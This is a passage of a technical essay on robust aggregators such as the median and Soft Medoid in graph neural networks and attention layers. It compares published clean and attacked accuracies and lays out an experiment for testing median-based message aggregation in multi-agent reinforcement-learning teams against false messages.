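| Citeseer | 71.2% | 71.7% | 72.4% | 13.2% | 23.7% | 24.5% |
| PubMed | 85.7% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 7.6% | 25.3% | 24.7% |

The median did not lower accuracy on clean graphs, and on Citeseer it raised accuracy by more than a point. When the attacker could change only other papers' citations, the median's advantage was between 10 and 19 points. Its accuracy under attack in the table is still low because many papers have few citations. The average paper in Cora-ML has fewer than seven inputs, including itself, so five false ones can easily outnumber the true ones.

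The trimmed mean adds little independent evidence. Chen and colleagues drop 45% of the values at each end, rounded down, which leaves exactly the median for any node with ten or fewer inputs. They did not test a lighter trim, such as $b=1$ among five inputs.

*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* does report a loss on clean data. The table gives its results on Cora ML, a graph of papers linked by citations. The base model is a diffusion network, which also links each paper to others several citations away. The certificate score is the share of papers that are classified correctly and provably stay correct under attack, summed over many attack sizes. It is computed for a majority vote of the network's predictions on randomly altered copies of the graph. The last column gives accuracy after an attack in which the number of changed links equals a quarter of the number in the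 graph.

| Aggregator in the diffusion network | Clean accuracy | Certificate score | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 83.5% | 1.98 | 62.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.1% | 2.38 | not reported |
| Hard medoid | 72.4% | 4.05 | not reported |
| Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 82.3% | 4.31 | 65.6% |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.5$ | 79.5% | 5.07 | 68.0% |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 77.0% | 5.60 | 71.9% |

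At $T=1$ the Soft Medoid was both more accurate and more robust than the coordinate-wise median. The hard medoid had the lowest clean accuracy, probably because it returns one neighbour's entire vector, including its errors. When each message is a single number, the medoid of five messages is their median, with 70% efficiency. For long vectors with independent errors, all five messages are about equally far from the truth, so the medoid is little better than a randomly chosen message and its efficiency approaches 20%. The coordinate-wise median stays at 70% because it is computed separately for each coordinate.

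Whether a clean loss is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If the robust network loses $C$ points on clean data and gains $G$ points under attack, it does better on average when the share of cases under attack exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{C}{C+G}$$

For the Soft Medoid, $p^*$ is 27% at $T=1$ and 41% at $T=0.2$. Few systems are attacked that often, so the reason to use the lower temperature is to avoid the worst outcomes rather than to improve average accuracy.

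### Why one comparison found a loss and the other didn't

The similarity of the neighbours seems a better explanation than their number. Papers several citations away are less likely to share the node's topic, so their vectors are less like repeated estimates of one quantity and more like private facts. Neither paper tests this explanation directly. The diffusion network does give each node more neighbours, up to 64, but for normal errors this lowers the median's efficiency only from about 68% to 64% and makes both aggregators more accurate.

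The networks also had different amounts of training data. Chen and colleagues labelled 10% of the papers, or 281 in Cora-ML, while the diffusion networks had 20 labelled papers per topic, or 140 in total. A network with fewer labels has less opportunity to learn vectors that suit its aggregator. This fits the idea that encoders can adapt to a median, but the base networks and training schedules also differed.

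Results on Citeseer complicate all these explanations. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* reports in its appendix that the diffusion network reached 72.5% on Citeseer with the median and 70.3% with the weighted mean, using the same limit on neighbours and the same number of labels per topic as on Cora ML. Citeseer was also where the median helped Chen and colleagues most on clean data. The graph must therefore affect the result. A larger share of Citeseer's citations may connect papers on different topics, so a median would filter out misleading neighbours even when nobody is attacking.

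The size of the loss on Cora ML is also uncertain. The appendix gives 82.5% for the mean and 80.4% for the median, a gap of 2.1 points instead of 3.4. Each configuration was run with only three random seeds.

### Smaller losses with softer aggregators

A year later, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* tested the Soft Median in two networks. In a diffusion network on Cora ML, it lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 82.4%. After an attack that made link changes equal to 10% of the graph's link count, accuracy was 75.2% with the Soft Median and 67.4% without it. The other network, PPRGo, is closer to a communicating team because it encodes each node separately and then combines the vectors only once. There, the Soft Median lowered clean accuracy from 82.6% to 82.1% and raised attacked accuracy from 70.0% to 77.0%. The Soft Median breaks even when attacks make up 19% of cases for the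 diffusion network and 7% for PPRGo. PPRGo's clean loss may be smaller because it aggregates once, while a network with two aggregation layers discards information twice.

The paper warns that robustness may reduce accuracy for particular groups of users. An agent team could likewise do worse in the rare episodes where only one agent sees something important, and its average clean return might not show this.

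*Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attention layer based on the median-of-means principle. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average over all positions in a sequence. This layer instead draws several random subsets of positions, measures how closely each subset matches the current query, and applies attention only to the subset with the median match. Han and colleagues expected it to perform worse on clean data because it uses only part of the sequence.

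In language modelling, the layer slightly worsened results on clean text, raising perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 34.3 to 34.7. When the test replaced selected words with a meaningless token, perplexity fell from 74.6 to 52.1. In image classification, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.9% on clean images but rose from 41.8% to 43.8% under the strongest of three attacks. On five sets of time series with no attack, the layer raised accuracy on two and lowered it on three.

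Han and colleagues also built a layer that gives unusual inputs less weight instead of discarding whole subsets. It improved the clean results too, with a perplexity of 32.2 and an image accuracy of 73.2%. However, median-of-means attention lacks a median's guarantee because it still averages within the chosen subset, so a lying agent whose message is in that subset could have unlimited influence.

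These results date from 2020 to 2022, and later tests found that such defences help less than first estimated. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) tested seven defences, including the Soft Median, with attacks tailored to each. Measured robustness was on average 40% lower than with attacks designed for an undefended network. The Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than its original evaluation suggested. A smaller gain under attack raises the break-even share, so the figures above are probably too favourable.

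Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness across the defences. More accurate networks tended to be more robust, so a loss of clean accuracy is not a sign that a defence is working.

### The comparison to run on agent teams

The central experiment trains one team through a mean and another through a median, then runs both teams with each aggregator. Write $R_{\text{mean,med}}$ for the return of a team trained with the mean and run with the median, and name the other three combinations in the same way. A fifth condition separates the encoders from the receiver. It keeps the mean-trained encoders fixed, installs the median and trains only the receiver further, which gives a return of $R^*$. The difference in clean return between the two fully trained teams then splits into two parts:

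$$R_{\text{mean,mean}}-R_{\text{med,med}}=\big(R_{\text{mean,mean}}-R^*\big)-\big(R_{\text{med,med}}-R^*\big)$$

The first bracket is the loss from applying a median to messages designed for averaging, after the receiver has been retrained. The second is the improvement from training the encoders through the median as well. If the mean-trained team scores 90 points, the same team with a median and a retrained receiver scores 75, and the median-trained team scores 85, then the median lowers the score by 15 points and training the encoders through it recovers 10 of them.

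Han and colleagues argue that when the training data are clean, robust attention is needed only after training. Their experiments don't test this claim because they used robust attention both during and after training. For a team, the claim would mean that $R_{\text{mean,med}}$ is about as high as $R_{\text{med,med}}$.

Running the median-trained team with a mean instead of a median is a check for brackets that takes little compute. The clean return should barely change if the senders share an estimate, but it should fall if private values are sent between brackets, because the mean shrinks those values.

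Both teams need the same network sizes, number of environment steps and random seeds. Their learning rates can differ but should be tuned with equal effort. A median's output moves further per step than a mean's, so for a median-trained team with five senders, the search should extend down to at least a fifth of the mean-trained team's best learning rate. Chen and colleagues and *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* both used a learning rate of 0.01 for every aggregator, which may have favoured one over another. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the undefended network as well as the defences, and the undefended network then outperformed almost half of the defences. For an agent team, a fair baseline is a mean-trained team whose receivers enforce the permitted message range.

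Any extra loss should apply to both teams. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning under Constrained Communications*, Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) trained agents that combine messages by attention, with a consensus loss that penalises differences between neighbouring agents' combined vectors. If only the median-trained team had such a loss, the loss could narrow the honest spread by itself, and readers would wrongly attribute the effect to the median.

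The number of training runs limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. In one StarCraft II scenario with six agents and short-range communication, Shaik and colleagues report a win rate of 77% with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. If separate training runs vary that much, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 10 runs per team. Detecting a 3-point difference, similar to the loss on Cora ML, takes about 100 runs per team.

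The choice of task matters as much as the number of runs. At least one task should give agents overlapping views of the same quantity, and at least one should give each agent facts that the others lack, because results from one kind of task would be weak evidence about the other.

### Learning speed and final return

A median-trained team may learn more slowly without ending up worse. By the earlier calculation, its gradient can be up to five times as noisy with five senders, so after equal training it may be further from its best performance. The experiment should report how many steps each team needs to reach a fixed return, such as 80% of the mean-trained team's final value, and the return after both learning curves have levelled off. If the median-trained team is still improving when the planned training ends, training it for up to five times as many steps would show whether noise was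 the cause.

If the curve levels off at a lower return, the remaining possibilities are that some senders get no gradient or that the median discards something the task requires. A third team, trained on hard medians with the straight-through method, can help tell these apart because more of its senders get a gradient. If this team closes the gap, the missing gradients were the problem. If it doesn't, lost information is the more likely cause, though the method's biased gradient could also be the cause.

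### Three tests with false messages

After training, the experimenter replaces one sender's message with each of three substitutes. The first is an outlier, far outside anything an honest agent would send. The second is an extreme value within the honest range, which a receiver can't reject as impossible. The third is a swapped message, the honest but outdated kind used in the redundancy tests. Each test should again cover every sender in turn.

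The table shows the typical error, in metres, to expect in a team's combined estimate of a distance. The true distance is around 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and senders never report more than 10 metres. Each sender's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres.

| Fifth sender's message | Mean | Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
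| Far outlier, 100 metres too high | 20 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Extreme value in range, 10 metres | 1.0 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Swapped honest message | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The median looks about 300 times as accurate as the mean with a far outlier, but only about four times as accurate with a swapped message. Reporting only the outlier result would exaggerate the benefit, particularly if the deployed receiver will reject impossible values anyway.

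The far outlier and the in-range extreme have the same effect on a hard median if both lie beyond the honest messages. They can affect a Soft Medoid differently, so a soft layer needs to be tested with both.

Each result under attack should be reported alongside the team's clean return, which is its return without an attack. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, report both for teams whose messages they altered, and some of the alterations raised the reward. They take this as evidence against their assumption that the teams were well trained, because a false message shouldn't improve on a well-trained team's best action. If the same happens here, the teams need more training before their robustness can be usefully compared.

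### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The mean-trained team loses little clean return when run with a median and resists all three tests | Its messages already agree, so the designer can install the median without training the encoders through it |
| The swap costs clean return, but retraining the receiver recovers it | The median preserves the necessary information, but the receiver had learned to interpret averages |
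| Only the team trained through the median recovers the clean return, and it resists false values | The encoders have adapted, which is the strongest case for robust aggregation in the loop |
| The median-trained team matches the clean return, but one in-range extreme does serious damage | The honest spread is wide, possibly because of brackets |
| The median-trained team's clean return stays low, even with the straight-through method | The task probably depends on private facts |
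| Swapped messages from one sender harm both teams | That sender has information that the others don't repeat |
| No false message harms either team, and a team without communication earns as much | The receivers aren't using the messages |

If the median-trained team has a lower clean return but does better under attack, the break-even formula applies to returns as well. A team that scores 2 points less than the mean-trained team when every agent is honest and 30 points more when one lies has the higher average return if more than about one episode in 16 includes a liar. The gain should be measured using the strongest attack available against each team, since an attack designed for the mean-trained team would make the median look better than it is.
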